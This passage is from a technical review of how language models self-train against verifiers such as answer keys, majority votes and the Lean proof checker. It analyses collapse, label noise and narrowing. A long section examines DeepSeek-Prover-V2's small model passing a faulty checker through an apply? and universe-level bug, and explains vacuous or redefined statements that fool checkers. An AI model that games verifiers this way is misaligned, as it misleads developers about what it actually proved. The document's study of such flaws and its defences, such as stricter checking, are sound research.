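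Some of the models started from human-written solutions and others from a prompt with five worked examples. The verifier was either the answer key or a reward model, a second network that estimates after each step whether the solution will end in the right answer. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

| Training | Choice among the 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
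|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, then rounds with the answer key | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions only | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions, then rounds with the answer key | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Five examples, then rounds with the answer key | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five examples, then rounds with a reward model | Reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
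| Human solutions only | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions, then rounds with a reward model | Reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

In the first row, about one in five correct answers rested on flawed reasoning. If every wrong answer also counts as flawed, an answer key would have accepted 39% of the flawed solutions. This figure, the key's blind-spot rate when used to check reasoning, is uncertain. It would be 20% if a solution counted as flawed only when both annotators found a mistake, and 51% if one annotator was enough.

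The second and third rows come closest to a test of whether the loop makes reasoning worse. After training on human-written solutions, further rounds with the answer key reduced wrong answers by about two points. The share of flawed reasoning barely changed, and the difference was well within the annotators' disagreement. This is mild evidence against rapid growth of lucky answers, at least for a model that has already learned good solutions. The same comparison isn't possible for the model that started from five examples, because the table doesn't give its reasoning error before training. Uesato and colleagues discarded that model's older samples each round because the early ones contained many reasoning errors that they didn't want it to learn.

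The reward model was better than the answer key at detecting flawed reasoning. It was trained only on whether the final answer was right, yet its predictions agreed more closely with human judgements of each step than with those training labels. It gave low scores to solutions that reached the correct answer by luck, perhaps because a lucky answer is hard to predict from the steps. Uesato and colleagues caution that the effect may be specific to GSM8K.

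### Majority vote as the verifier

For problems without an answer key, a common substitute is to draw many answers from the model and treat the most frequent one as correct. This works because the most frequent answer is right more often than a single attempt. The verifier then depends on the model's own answers, so it changes as the model changes.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that for a single problem, training on this reward drives the initially most likely answer towards certainty, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose a model faces ten problems. On six of them, it gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other four, it gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Its accuracy on a single try is 44%. After training, it always answers the first six correctly and the other four incorrectly, so its accuracy is 60%. The theory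 thus predicts that accuracy will rise and then level off, with the model still wrong on problems where its most likely answer was wrong at the start.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, also found the gain, but on large problem sets it was followed by a decline rather than a plateau. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning and took a new vote over 32 answers per problem at every training step, so the model went through hundreds of small updates rather than a few separate rounds. They checked progress independently against the answer keys of three sets of competition problems that were not in the training data.

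At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate as the original. When it trained on MATH or on old problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, it matched a model trained with the real answer key. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of the final accuracy of the model trained with the key. It then got much worse, while the model trained with the key kept improving. It had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. Its agreement with itself rose sharply at the same time, so the collapse did not show in the training reward, as in Rajput and colleagues' cascade. The KL divergence from the original model also jumped. The same collapse occurred on MATH after more than two passes through the problems.

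A model trained only for agreement can score perfectly by giving the same answer to every question, which can be easier to learn than mathematics. The theory that treats each problem separately does not account for this collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces it to updates that push the answers to many problems in the same direction. In one set-up, removing this shared push prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. Collapse was also worse with more training problems and when the starting model was less certain. In a full network, however, removing one shared push only moved the instability to another, and the model still lost accuracy.

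A test by Shafayat and colleagues fits this account. They applied the method to only the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. For nearly every problem, the model came to give the same answer each time, as the simple theory predicts, and its accuracy stayed high. With so few problems, its attempts at each one apparently stopped disagreeing, which left nothing to train on, before it learned to give a single answer to all of them.

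The collapse can take different forms. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained by majority vote learned to put a consistent wrong answer in the final-answer box, while most of its reasoning stayed orderly. Sensible reasoning followed by a wrong answer is the reverse of what Uesato and colleagues found. The model's scores on programming and general knowledge stayed similar. Training that rewarded the model's confidence concentrated probability on a few words and affected other tasks differently.

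*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) examines various rewards that a model derives from its own output and reports that all of them eventually led to collapse, whatever the settings. These rewards help as long as the answers the model is more confident in tend to be correct. The paper gives preliminary evidence that rewards from outside the model may avoid this limit.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to keep most of the gain. The first was to stop training at the peak, which they could locate with a labelled sample of 1% of the DAPO problems. The second was to train on the easiest third of the problems, where the majority answer is more often right. The model then kept improving for three passes through the data. The third was to take all the votes once, from the original model, and never update them. Training on these fixed labels was stable and reached about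 the same accuracy. Many of the labels must have been wrong, but the wrong answers differed from problem to problem, so giving the same answer to every problem would no longer have earned a reward.

### Loops that write their own questions

In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a language model produces both the problems and their labels. The method starts with two copies of the same model, called the Challenger and the Solver. The Challenger learns to write mathematics questions to which the Solver gives the same answer about half the time. It then writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. If the most common answer appears three to seven times, the question enters the training set with that answer as its label. The Solver then trains on that set.

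Huang and colleagues followed Qwen3-4B-Base for four rounds. They measured the Solver on seven mathematics benchmarks with answer keys, where the model averaged 42.6 before the first round, and used Google's Gemini to check the self-generated labels. They also tested a version in which one model serves in both roles.

| Round | Two models: benchmark average | Two models: correct labels | One model: benchmark average | One model: correct labels |
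|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

The ordinary version gained 5.5 points in the first round and only one more point over the next two rounds, while the share of correct labels fell below half. A second check with GPT-4o on other questions gave higher shares of 79%, 69% and 63% for the first three rounds. Both checkers can make mistakes, so the decline is better established than the exact percentages.

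Harder questions explain some of the decline in label quality. The Solver from round one answered 59% of the round-one questions correctly but only 47% of the round-three questions. However, the untrained model scored 48.0%, 52.5% and 44.0% on the questions from rounds one, two and three. With 200 questions per round, these scores show no clear trend, so difficulty may not explain all of the decline.

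Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main reason for the later fall in accuracy. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline after a round in which 70.6% of the labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 48.8%. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, since larger models may tolerate more noise. They suggest instead that a model trained only on its own outputs loses variety.

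In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation more directly by keeping R-Zero's majority-vote labels and changing how the Challenger chooses questions. R-Zero penalises questions that share wording with others in the same batch, so its Challenger can still repeat questions from earlier rounds or reuse a problem with the chickens changed to cars. Li and colleagues had a coding model translate every question into a short program, which strips away the story, and penalised questions whose programs resembled earlier ones. Older questions made up about 30% of each training set.

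R-Zero's average on the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 49.1 in round three to 42.9 in round five, almost exactly where it had started. R-Diverse, which adds the new penalties, rose from 50.7 to 52.6. On the 8-billion-parameter model, R-Zero fell from 54.7 to 53.1 and R-Diverse rose from 55.4 to 56.5. The share of new R-Zero questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to earlier ones grew from 71% to 84%, while R-Diverse's share fell from 59% to 53%. However, the larger R-Diverse model's score on the 2025 AIME dropped from 17.7 to 12.2 between rounds three and five, below the untrained model's 16.7.

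*Survive or Collapse* (2026) also finds that the choice of problems matters more than the reward. It compares loops with and without a strict gate, a rule that decides which self-written tasks may enter training. Training with the gate was stable under every reward tested, even one based only on agreement among the model's own answers, while no reward was enough to keep it stable without the gate. When the solver was rewarded for agreeing with itself, giving the task-writer access to correct answers sped up the collapse. The tasks were cleaner, and the solver reached a false consensus on them sooner.

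Self-made labels can also improve from round to round. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes EasyRL, which starts with some labelled problems and then labels others itself. The quality of its labels rose over three rounds, even though it was choosing harder problems. For the same settings, *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) reports that accuracy rose by the third round from 45.3 to 50.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 37.1 to 40.3 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Further rounds helped little or made the models worse. The paper attributes this to accumulated label noise, which would mean that the early improvement in the labels didn't last.

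*MM-Zero* (2026) trains models that read images and text, without external data. Like R-Diverse, it kept improving them for five rounds. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics in three rounds, and its average accuracy was still rising in round five, at 56.6%. Another language model graded the answers. Five rounds are too few to call the loop stable, because R-Zero also looked stable for three.

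### One try and many tries

All these scores measure how often a model is right on one try, or on average over single tries. A second measure, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of k tries is right. If a model solves a given problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and the overall figure is the average over all problems. When k is large, raising p from 50% to 80% makes almost no difference, while a drop from 2% to 0.2% matters a great deal.

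Training can therefore move the two measures in opposite directions. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and a loop changes p in this way, raising it on the easy ones and lowering it on the hard ones. Single-try accuracy rises from 26% to 40%, but pass@100 falls from 93% to 59%. In the invented ten-problem case, majority-vote training raised single-try accuracy from 44% to 60% but lowered pass@10 from 96% to 60%, because the model stopped producing right answers to four of the problems.

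Limited sampling can hurt performance on hard problems, just as it can remove rare methods. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, there is a 52% chance that none of 32 sampled solutions is accepted. When that happens, the model trains only on other problems, whose methods may not suit this one.

Pass@k doesn't always fall. Singh and colleagues' largest model had a higher pass@k than the original at every k they tested, although the advantage was usually biggest at k = 1. Its majority-vote accuracy over 64 samples also rose, from 44.0% to 48.8%. But Wu and colleagues found that as single-try accuracy rose, solutions became less varied and performance fell on problems unlike those in training.

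The results are compatible, because a model can lose several ways of solving a problem and still solve it. The loops also differed in ways that could affect variety. ReST-EM restarts each round from the pretrained model and caps the number of solutions per problem. Wu and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's model, so any narrowing carried forward in the weights as well as in the data.

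When a model loses alternative solutions, its mistakes become harder to repair, because a verifier can only accept what the generator produces. If each attempt has a 2% chance of being correct, a sample of 32 contains a correct solution 48% of the time. At 0.2%, that falls to 6%, and replacing a bad verifier with a perfect one would achieve little. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes this danger in majority-vote training, where the right answer can vanish from the samples early on and no verifier or other selection method can then recover it. The timing of a correction therefore matters. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), describes a method called TTRL-Guard that detects when right answers are dropping out of the vote and intervenes before a wrong majority takes hold.

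### Keeping alternatives available

One remedy is to reward the model for varying its answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* proves that if this reward treats all answers alike, it can keep the right answer among the samples but cannot change which answer is most likely. If the most likely answer is wrong, the correction has to come from elsewhere, such as an occasional check against a real answer key.

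The results in R-Diverse support varying the problems. Removing its memory of earlier questions lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 3.0 points, removing the comparison by underlying method lowered it by 2.1, and leaving out the old questions lowered it by 1.4. Its Challenger also kept raising the difficulty, since the Solver from round one solved 55% of the first round's questions but 41% of the fifth's. These measurements concern the variety of questions, so they don't directly show that the Solver kept more ways of answering each one.

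Harder problems are useful only if the labels are good enough. With an answer key, they give the filter something to select once the model has mastered the easier ones. But a majority vote is wrong most often on these problems, which is presumably why Shafayat and colleagues did better with the easiest third. R-Zero compromises between difficulty and label accuracy by keeping only questions with three to seven matching answers. Without this rule, its average score fell from 49.1 to 47.4 in mathematics and from 31.2 to 26.7 in general reasoning.

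### What caused the declines

Verifier error caused the collapse on DAPO. The run with a real answer key used the same model and problems and kept improving, so overfitting to the problems can't explain the collapse. Fixed votes from the original model prevented it, so the damage came from letting the verifier change with the generator rather than from wrong labels themselves. The answers became uniform because the faulty verifier rewarded uniformity.

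In R-Zero, verifier error and narrowing occurred together, as the labels got worse and the questions became repetitive. The comparison with R-Diverse suggests that narrowing was the main cause of the decline, which disappeared even though the labelling method stayed the same. This isn't conclusive, because the more varied questions may also have received better labels.

Overfitting to the training problems is the most likely cause of the second-round loss on APPS, where accuracy rose on those problems but fell on new ones. Weak tests could produce the same pattern if the model had learned to pass them without solving the tasks. Running stricter tests on the accepted programs would distinguish the two explanations. The cause of the plateau that Wu and colleagues observed after four or five rounds is less clear. They also measured a loss of variety in the solutions, but their loop reused the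 same problems in every round, so overfitting could have stopped the improvement even if the solutions had stayed varied.

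## What has self-training shown when the verifier is a proof checker?

Unlike an answer key, a proof checker checks every step of a solution, and it always gives the same verdict on the same proof. Loops that use one come closer than most to having a perfect verifier, so they are useful for studying which errors remain when a solution can't pass just by reaching the right answer by luck.

Most of these self-training systems now use Lean, a programming language that can also express mathematics. The user states a theorem in Lean and writes a proof, usually as a series of commands called *tactics*. Lean expands the tactics into a fully explicit proof, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows the rules of logic. Even a complicated tactic full of bugs can't get an invalid proof accepted, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. Only the kernel has to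 be correct, and it is small enough for specialists to inspect closely and rewrite independently as a cross-check.

### How provers train on their own proofs

Polu and Sutskever (2020) applied the loop to theorem proving by training a language model to write proofs in Metamath, an older formal system, and then training it further on the results of its proof searches. Polu and colleagues (2022) moved to Lean and gave the model statements of varied difficulty, without proofs. Over repeated rounds, the model proved the easier statements, trained on those proofs and went on to harder ones. For the same amount of computing, alternating search with training worked much better than search alone.

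*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent version, in which each round the prover attempts only the problems still unsolved, and the proofs that Lean accepts are added to the training set. If Lean accepted an invalid proof, the prover would therefore stop looking for a valid proof of that theorem.

Ren and colleagues break hard problems into smaller claims to get training data from them. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, plans a proof in ordinary language and writes a Lean sketch that states each intermediate claim but leaves its proof blank. A smaller prover with 7 billion parameters then tries to prove the claims one at a time. For example, the first claims in the finished model's proof of a 1992 olympiad problem about integers 1 < p < q < r are that p is at least 2, q at least 3 and r at least 4. The claims in the sketches also become training problems,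 which gives the loop problems of intermediate difficulty.

The finished system has a direct mode, which writes Lean code immediately, and a reasoning mode, which first works out a plan in words. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a 671-billion-parameter model on direct proofs from expert iteration and on a few hundred worked examples with DeepSeek-V3's reasoning. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with GRPO, sampling 32 proofs for each of 256 problems at every step and giving a reward of 1 for a verified proof and 0 otherwise. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version on outputs from the large model's reinforcement learning and on the direct proofs from expert iteration, then applied the same reinforcement learning to it.

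The evaluation used miniF2F, a set of 488 formalised problems from competitions and similar sources. Half of these problems were used in training, and the other half served as the test. The large model in reasoning mode proved 61.9% of the test half with one attempt per problem, 82.4% with 32 attempts and 88.9% with 8,192. On PutnamBench, a set of problems from an American undergraduate competition, it was credited with solving 49 of 658. These scores are for the finished model, so they don't show how much each round of training contributed.

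Other provers extend the loop in different ways. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, continues training when it is given a hard problem, by generating variations of the problem and learning from those. *Goedel-Prover-V2* creates its own problems of increasing difficulty, learns to correct failed proofs from Lean's error messages, and averages several checkpoints to keep its attempts diverse. Its 8-billion-parameter model reached 84.6% on miniF2F with 32 attempts, slightly more than DeepSeek's model, which is about 80 times larger. Its 32-billion-parameter model solved 86 PutnamBench problems with 184 attempts each. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) also learns from its own experience and is aimed at undergraduate-level theorems.

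### Where a wrong result can get through

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces the steps from a problem in ordinary language to a reported score. The proof checker's kernel certifies only that a particular proof establishes a particular formal statement, so the steps before and after have to be checked some other way. This leaves three places where a wrong result can pass.

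If Lean's kernel accepts an invalid proof, Lean has a soundness bug. This would be the most serious failure, because a single proof of a false statement can be used to prove anything. Users can also weaken the guarantee themselves. The tactic `native_decide` settles a claim by running compiled code, so the user has to trust Lean's whole compiler as well as the kernel. Compiler bugs have produced "proofs" of False, the proposition that is false by definition. A file can also declare the theorem itself as a new axiom, and then the proof only has to cite that axiom.

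Training pipelines usually run Lean on a file and interpret its output rather than calling the kernel directly. Both the output and the pipeline's interpretation of it can be wrong.

A person or a model has to translate the original problem into a formal statement in Lean. If the translation is wrong, the kernel can certify a valid proof of a different problem.

A mistranslated statement is often a mistake about one problem, whereas a fault in the software may open an exploit that works on many.

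### The proofs that Lean never checked

DeepSeek's results were public by 30 April 2025. The next day, Lean users examined them in *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat site. One of them, Wang Jingting, had noticed that the two sample proofs in the paper's appendix both used a tactic called `apply?` and otherwise seemed to prove nothing of substance.

People writing proofs interactively use `apply?` to search Lean's library for results that might help with the current step. If none of them completes the step, `apply?` fills the gap with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Normally, Lean then warns that the theorem uses `sorry`, and a checker that looks for the warning will reject the proof.

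DeepSeek used Lean 4.9.0, where the warning could disappear. Zhu (2025) worked out how in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*:

1. The proof mentions an object whose *universe level*, roughly the size class of a type, Lean cannot determine. This is an error in itself. In the Putnam proofs, it came from `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that turns the size of a set into an ordinary number.
2. `apply?` fills its gap with a special form of `sorry`, which signals that Lean has already reported an error. In this case it hasn't.
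3. Lean suppresses error messages that contain this special `sorry`, since they normally just repeat an earlier complaint. It therefore drops the message about the universe level.
4. The universe error still stops Lean from processing the theorem any further. Lean never reaches the stage at which it would issue the warning about `sorry`, pass the proof to the kernel and record the theorem.

The resulting file compiles without errors or warnings but contains no theorem. Zhu reduced the trick to a three-line "proof" of False that compiled. Trying to use that theorem in another proof produced an error because the theorem didn't exist.

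Huajian Xin, who worked on the previous version of the prover, explained in Jiang's thread that that version's checker relied on Lean's messages and that the new version should use the same mechanism. A failure that produced no message therefore counted as a proof. Participants in the discussion identified three affected proofs. Two were the appendix examples, which the 7-billion-parameter model had written for Putnam problems from 2005 and 2007. The third, among DeepSeek's published miniF2F solutions, was a purported proof that n non-negative numbers whose product is 1 have a sum of at least n.

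Several standard checks would also have missed the problem, according to tests by Zhu and other users and to Rute's (2025) summary in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*.

| Check | What it does | Result for the false proofs in Lean 4.9.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Code editor | Shows Lean's errors and warnings | Missed them |
| `lake build` | Compiles the project | Missed them |
| lean4checker | Has the kernel recheck every recorded theorem | Missed them, because Lean had recorded no theorem |
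| `#print axioms` | Lists the assumptions a theorem depends on | Caught them, by reporting an unknown theorem |
| Lean autograder | Compares a student's file with a teacher's reference | Caught the trick, by reporting a missing theorem |
| SafeVerify | Rechecks theorems and compares them with the required statements | Caught the miniF2F proof, by reporting a missing theorem |

Lean 4.13.0 restored the missing messages. Zhu later found a related form of the bug that still worked in then-current versions, and Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.20.0.

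Jason Rute, who researches AI for mathematics, at first described the discovery as a soundness bug. Patrick Massot objected that the term has a precise meaning concerning the kernel, and that the main fault was a pipeline that never made sure the kernel had accepted the proof. Rute withdrew the description. In Zhu's thread, Kim Morrison called it a user interface bug, though "certainly a bad" one, and argued that any AI pipeline should itself check that the theorem it reports as proved is actually there.

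DeepSeek's verifier, which consisted of Lean and a script that read Lean's messages, accepted false proofs. Massot and Morrison are still right about Lean, because its kernel never checked these proofs and so never accepted them.

### How much the scores changed

The effect on miniF2F was small. DeepSeek had published 439 solutions, 217 for the test half and 222 for the half used in training. Only one, in the training half, contained `apply?`. Removing this false proof left the headline score of 88.9% unchanged and lowered the score on the training half by 0.4 percentage points. When users rechecked all the solutions with `#print axioms`, the only other problem was a proof that needed about 18 gigabytes of memory, and it passed on a larger machine.

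The PutnamBench result, which had attracted the most attention, took longer to settle because the solutions weren't public. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the benchmark, ran SafeVerify on the 49 proofs behind the official result. All of them passed, so the bug in Lean hadn't affected the score. He then compared the formal statements with the original problems and found that slight translation mistakes had made two of them much easier than intended. DeepSeek's model didn't prove the corrected versions, so its score dropped to 47 out of 657.

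The pipeline falsely accepted one in 439 of the published miniF2F solutions. Uesato and colleagues found flawed reasoning behind 12% to 20% of the correct answers from models trained with an answer key and sampled by majority vote. The comparison is loose because DeepSeek published only one chosen proof per problem, and the rate among all proofs accepted in training could differ. Still, a difference this large suggests that checking each step removes most of the errors that an answer key lets through.

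### Did training amplify the exploit?

The strongest sign of a learned habit comes from the PutnamBench scores that Ren and colleagues reported for the smaller model in the first version of their paper, before anyone had found the bug.

| Model and mode | 32 attempts | 128 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, direct | 11 | 15 | 23 |
| 7 billion, reasoning | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 671 billion, direct | 9 | 11 | 16 |
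| 671 billion, reasoning | 22 | 33 | 49 |

In direct mode, the small model solved more problems than the much larger one, and twice as many as it did when it reasoned first. It solved thirteen problems that the large model had failed to solve. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", Ren and colleagues reported that the small model "frequently employs" `Cardinal.toNat` and a related lemma, which were absent from the large model's outputs. They interpreted this as a technique for handling finite sets. Zhu later said he strongly suspected that all of the small model's uses of `Cardinal.toNat` were the same error.

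A corrected edition appeared in the summer of 2025. According to users who compared the two editions, it acknowledges that the small model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems and repeats that the large model did not show this behaviour. The word "frequently" is vague about how common the pattern was, and it doesn't separate attempts that only mentioned `Cardinal.toNat` from attempts that passed because of the bug.

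The developers ran the small model in direct mode on 649 problems, with up to 1,024 attempts at each, and at most 23 problems passed, so the exploit can have worked on no more than 23. If a working version of the exploit had been equally likely on every problem, it could have appeared in at most about one attempt in 28,000. The model probably used it often on a few problems about the sizes of sets instead, and hardly ever elsewhere, which also fits the original description.

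That is far from the takeover the odds rule predicts for an exploit that always passes. Rute was surprised that the model didn't use `apply?` more, since the tactic could apparently solve anything. One likely reason is that `apply?` normally triggers the warning about `sorry`. The trick works only if the same proof also contains an unresolved universe level, so a model that copied just one of the two would gain nothing.

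It is also unclear where the small model got the habit. It probably didn't copy the large model, whose outputs didn't show the pattern. The habit could have come from the expert-iteration proofs, the small model's own reinforcement learning, or a tendency it had before either. Ren and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as improving the reasoning mode, while the strange PutnamBench scores appeared in the direct mode, which learned from expert iteration. This suggests that the habit came from the expert-iteration proofs, despite the paper's heading. But the large model also trained on those proofs and didn't show the pattern.

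The false miniF2F proof is some evidence that an exploit got into the training data. It probably dates from training, when the 7-billion-parameter prover was filling the gaps in DeepSeek-V3's sketches, so it probably entered the training set with the other accepted proofs. One user, posting as GasStationManager, attributed it to the large model, because the corrected edition removes one solved algebra problem from a table of that model's results. But according to the table's caption in the first edition, the solutions for this half of miniF2F came from the training process itself, and the large model was tried afterwards on the problems that remained. The table lists two additional successes from that last step, both in a category other than algebra.

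Xin said he had not seen `apply?` in any proof from the previous version, which used the same kind of checker, so its use seems to have begun or become noticeable between the two versions. But the developers also changed the training problems, the output length and how they broke problems up, and any of these changes could have made `apply?` more common.

Training has not been shown to amplify the pattern. Ren and colleagues rewarded proofs that passed a faulty check, and one of the resulting models exploited the fault. This is consistent with amplification, but without counts of the exploit from successive rounds, nobody can tell whether its share grew, stayed level or had already peaked. *LeanTree* (2025), which describes a tool for proof search, rightly says only that the smaller model "might have learned" the trick. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) cites the episode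 as a case of reward hacking, which fairly describes the outcome. Ammanamanchi and colleagues go further, claiming that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that increases reward. Three proofs don't establish that, and the large model evidently didn't rely on this loophole in the 49 PutnamBench proofs that Tsoukalas checked.

### Valid proofs of the wrong theorem

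Errors in formal statements are harder to deal with because the kernel is correct to accept the proof. The simplest case is a theorem with contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a theorem that assumes a number is both positive and negative can conclude that 2 + 2 = 5. Logicians call such a theorem *vacuous*. The prover can prove it by finding the contradiction and ignoring the rest of the problem.

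Such contradictions are easy to introduce by accident. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example from CombiBench, a collection of 100 combinatorics problems. The original problem concerns a sequence's smallest period, the least number of places after which it repeats. The Lean version expressed this by assuming that no number below N is a period. But zero is below N, and it counts as a period because any sequence matches itself when shifted by zero places. The assumption could never be true, so the theorem had a trivial proof. The corrected edition of DeepSeek's paper describes its model exploiting contradictory assumptions in a CombiBench problem, apparently this one.

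Other mistranslations leave a statement meaningful but too easy. One problem requires proving an inequality and finding when the two sides are equal, but the Lean version requires only the inequality. Lean's conventions can also give a statement a different meaning from the one a mathematician would expect. Subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero.

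Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five widely used benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, and found 4,833 possible faults. Lean mechanically confirmed 398 of these (the paper also says 399), for instance with a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions contradict each other. Neither count gives an error rate, because several of the collections are copies of one another, so the same mistake can count more than once, and many of the unconfirmed warnings may be false alarms. They also report that such faults can raise or lower a prover's score, since some statements become trivial and others become impossible to prove.

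False and vacuous statements affect a training loop differently. The checker never accepts a proof of a false statement, so these statements waste attempts but add nothing to the training set. Vacuous statements are easy to prove, and their proofs are added. Suppose 850 of 1,000 statements are sound, 100 are false and 50 are vacuous. If the prover solves 20% of the sound statements and 90% of the vacuous ones, it proves 170 sound theorems and 45 vacuous ones. Vacuous statements then make up 21% of the solved problems, though they were only 5% of the original collection. If the prover improves until it solves 60% of the sound statements, and still solves 90% of the vacuous ones, their share falls to 8%, so the distortion is worst in the early rounds.

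Training on these proofs could teach a prover to look for contradictions before attempting the mathematics. This habit would help only on vacuous statements, so its spread depends on how many of them the training set contains. This matters more when a model has translated a large training set into Lean, because nobody will have read most of the statements. Ren and colleagues included such translations among their training problems, but nobody appears to have measured whether their prover acquired the habit.

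Rute recommends a filter from DeepSeek's first prover paper, in which the prover tries to disprove each statement and, separately, to derive a contradiction from its assumptions. If either attempt succeeds, the developers discard the statement. This catches only contradictions the prover can find. A better prover in a later round may find more, so it makes sense to repeat the filter as training goes on, including on problems the loop has already solved.

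Neither test detects a statement that is true and consistent but weaker than the original. The two faulty PutnamBench statements were apparently of this sort, and Tsoukalas found them by reading the formal versions alongside the originals. Language models can help with such comparisons, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues want a person to confirm what the models flag.

The problem is more severe when the model helps write the statement it must satisfy. In program verification, the counterpart of a theorem is a specification of what the program must do. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) addresses this risk in a system that translates verified programs from Dafny, an established verification language, into Verus, a newer verifier for Rust programs.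 The model translates both the program and its specification, so it could pass the verifier by making the specification trivial.

The verifier accepts a trivial program that satisfies a trivial specification, so AlphaVerus includes a separate step that removes translations in which the specification or the program no longer matches the original. Accepted translations serve as examples in later prompts, and the model's weights stay fixed. A bad translation could still mislead later rounds, but deleting it from the examples would remove its influence. That wouldn't work if the model had been trained on it.

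### Stricter checking

The simplest response to the DeepSeek incident is to forbid the tactic involved. *LeanTree* bans `apply?` unless the user asks for it, which blocks this exploit but not others. Most of the advice from the discussion was more general and concerned the tests a proof should pass before a checker accepts it.

Rute proposed a standard tool, supported by the Lean community, that would check the proof with the kernel, allow only approved axioms and compare the finished theorem with a reference copy of the statement. The approved list would include Lean's three standard axioms but not `sorry`. The Lean community has since released comparator, a trusted evaluator that permits a conservative set of axioms and rules out tactics such as `native_decide`.

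The comparison with a reference matters because a prover that writes a whole file can change what the theorem means. A user in Jiang's thread demonstrated this by "proving" that the square root of 2 is 2. The file redefined Lean's square root notation to return its input unchanged, so the theorem still looked normal but followed immediately. Every step of the proof was valid, but SafeVerify rejected it because the theorem Lean had recorded differed from the one required.

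Relying on any single command is risky too. `#print axioms` would have exposed the false DeepSeek proofs, which produced no error message. But while investigating them, Zhu found a separate bug in Lean 4.19.0 that could make the command list no axioms for a theorem that used `sorry`. Lean did report an error when it processed that theorem, so a pipeline that checked for both errors and axioms would have caught both problems.

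Several participants, including GasStationManager, who wrote SafeVerify, wanted these checks used during training, not only in the final evaluation. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend using the strictest available verification in the reward. Checking proofs after training can correct a published score, as it did for miniF2F, but by then the model has already learned from whatever the weaker check accepted.

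Stricter checks can reject correct proofs. The miniF2F proof that needed 18 gigabytes was correct, but a checker with a normal memory limit would have rejected it. Moving to a newer version of Lean can also invalidate good proofs. When one user reran DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions under version 4.19.0, 73 failed, mostly because library theorems had been renamed. A developer who upgrades mid-training to close a loophole may therefore have to repair or discard a good part of the accumulated proofs, which helps explain why DeepSeek was still using an almost year-old version of Lean.

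## Which unscored traits are trained in along with accepted answers?

Fine-tuning trains a model on whole outputs, including features the verifier didn't check. A proof checker, for example, tests only whether a proof is valid, but a model trained on accepted proofs also learns from their length, variable names and comments. Checking only the final answer against an answer key leaves nearly everything else in the output unchecked, so solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning get into the training set.

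### How an unscored trait spreads

A trait that the verifier doesn't score can spread because outputs with it pass more often. For example, if solutions that restate the problem pass more often than the rest, restating becomes more common each round under the odds rule.

If a trait is unrelated to whether an answer passes the verifier, filtering leaves the share of answers with that trait unchanged on average, so a model that trains on its own accepted answers keeps the trait at the same level. The share changes only when the training text comes from a source in which the trait is more or less common, such as another model, a later version of the same model, or the same model with a different prompt.

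Suppose a generator compliments the user in 5% of its solutions, but in 80% when instructed to use a warm tone. The developers sample with that instruction, keep the solutions whose final number is correct, and delete the instruction before training. A generator that fits this data perfectly will compliment users 80% of the time without being asked. Further rounds without the instruction leave the share at 80%. If the developers instead add the instruction every time they sample, and it raises the odds of a compliment by the same factor each time, the share reaches 99.7% after the second round.

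In STaR's rationalisation step, the developers delete the hint from the prompt before training, but any habit that the hint encourages, such as arguing backwards from a known answer, stays in the training text.

### Training on honest answers only

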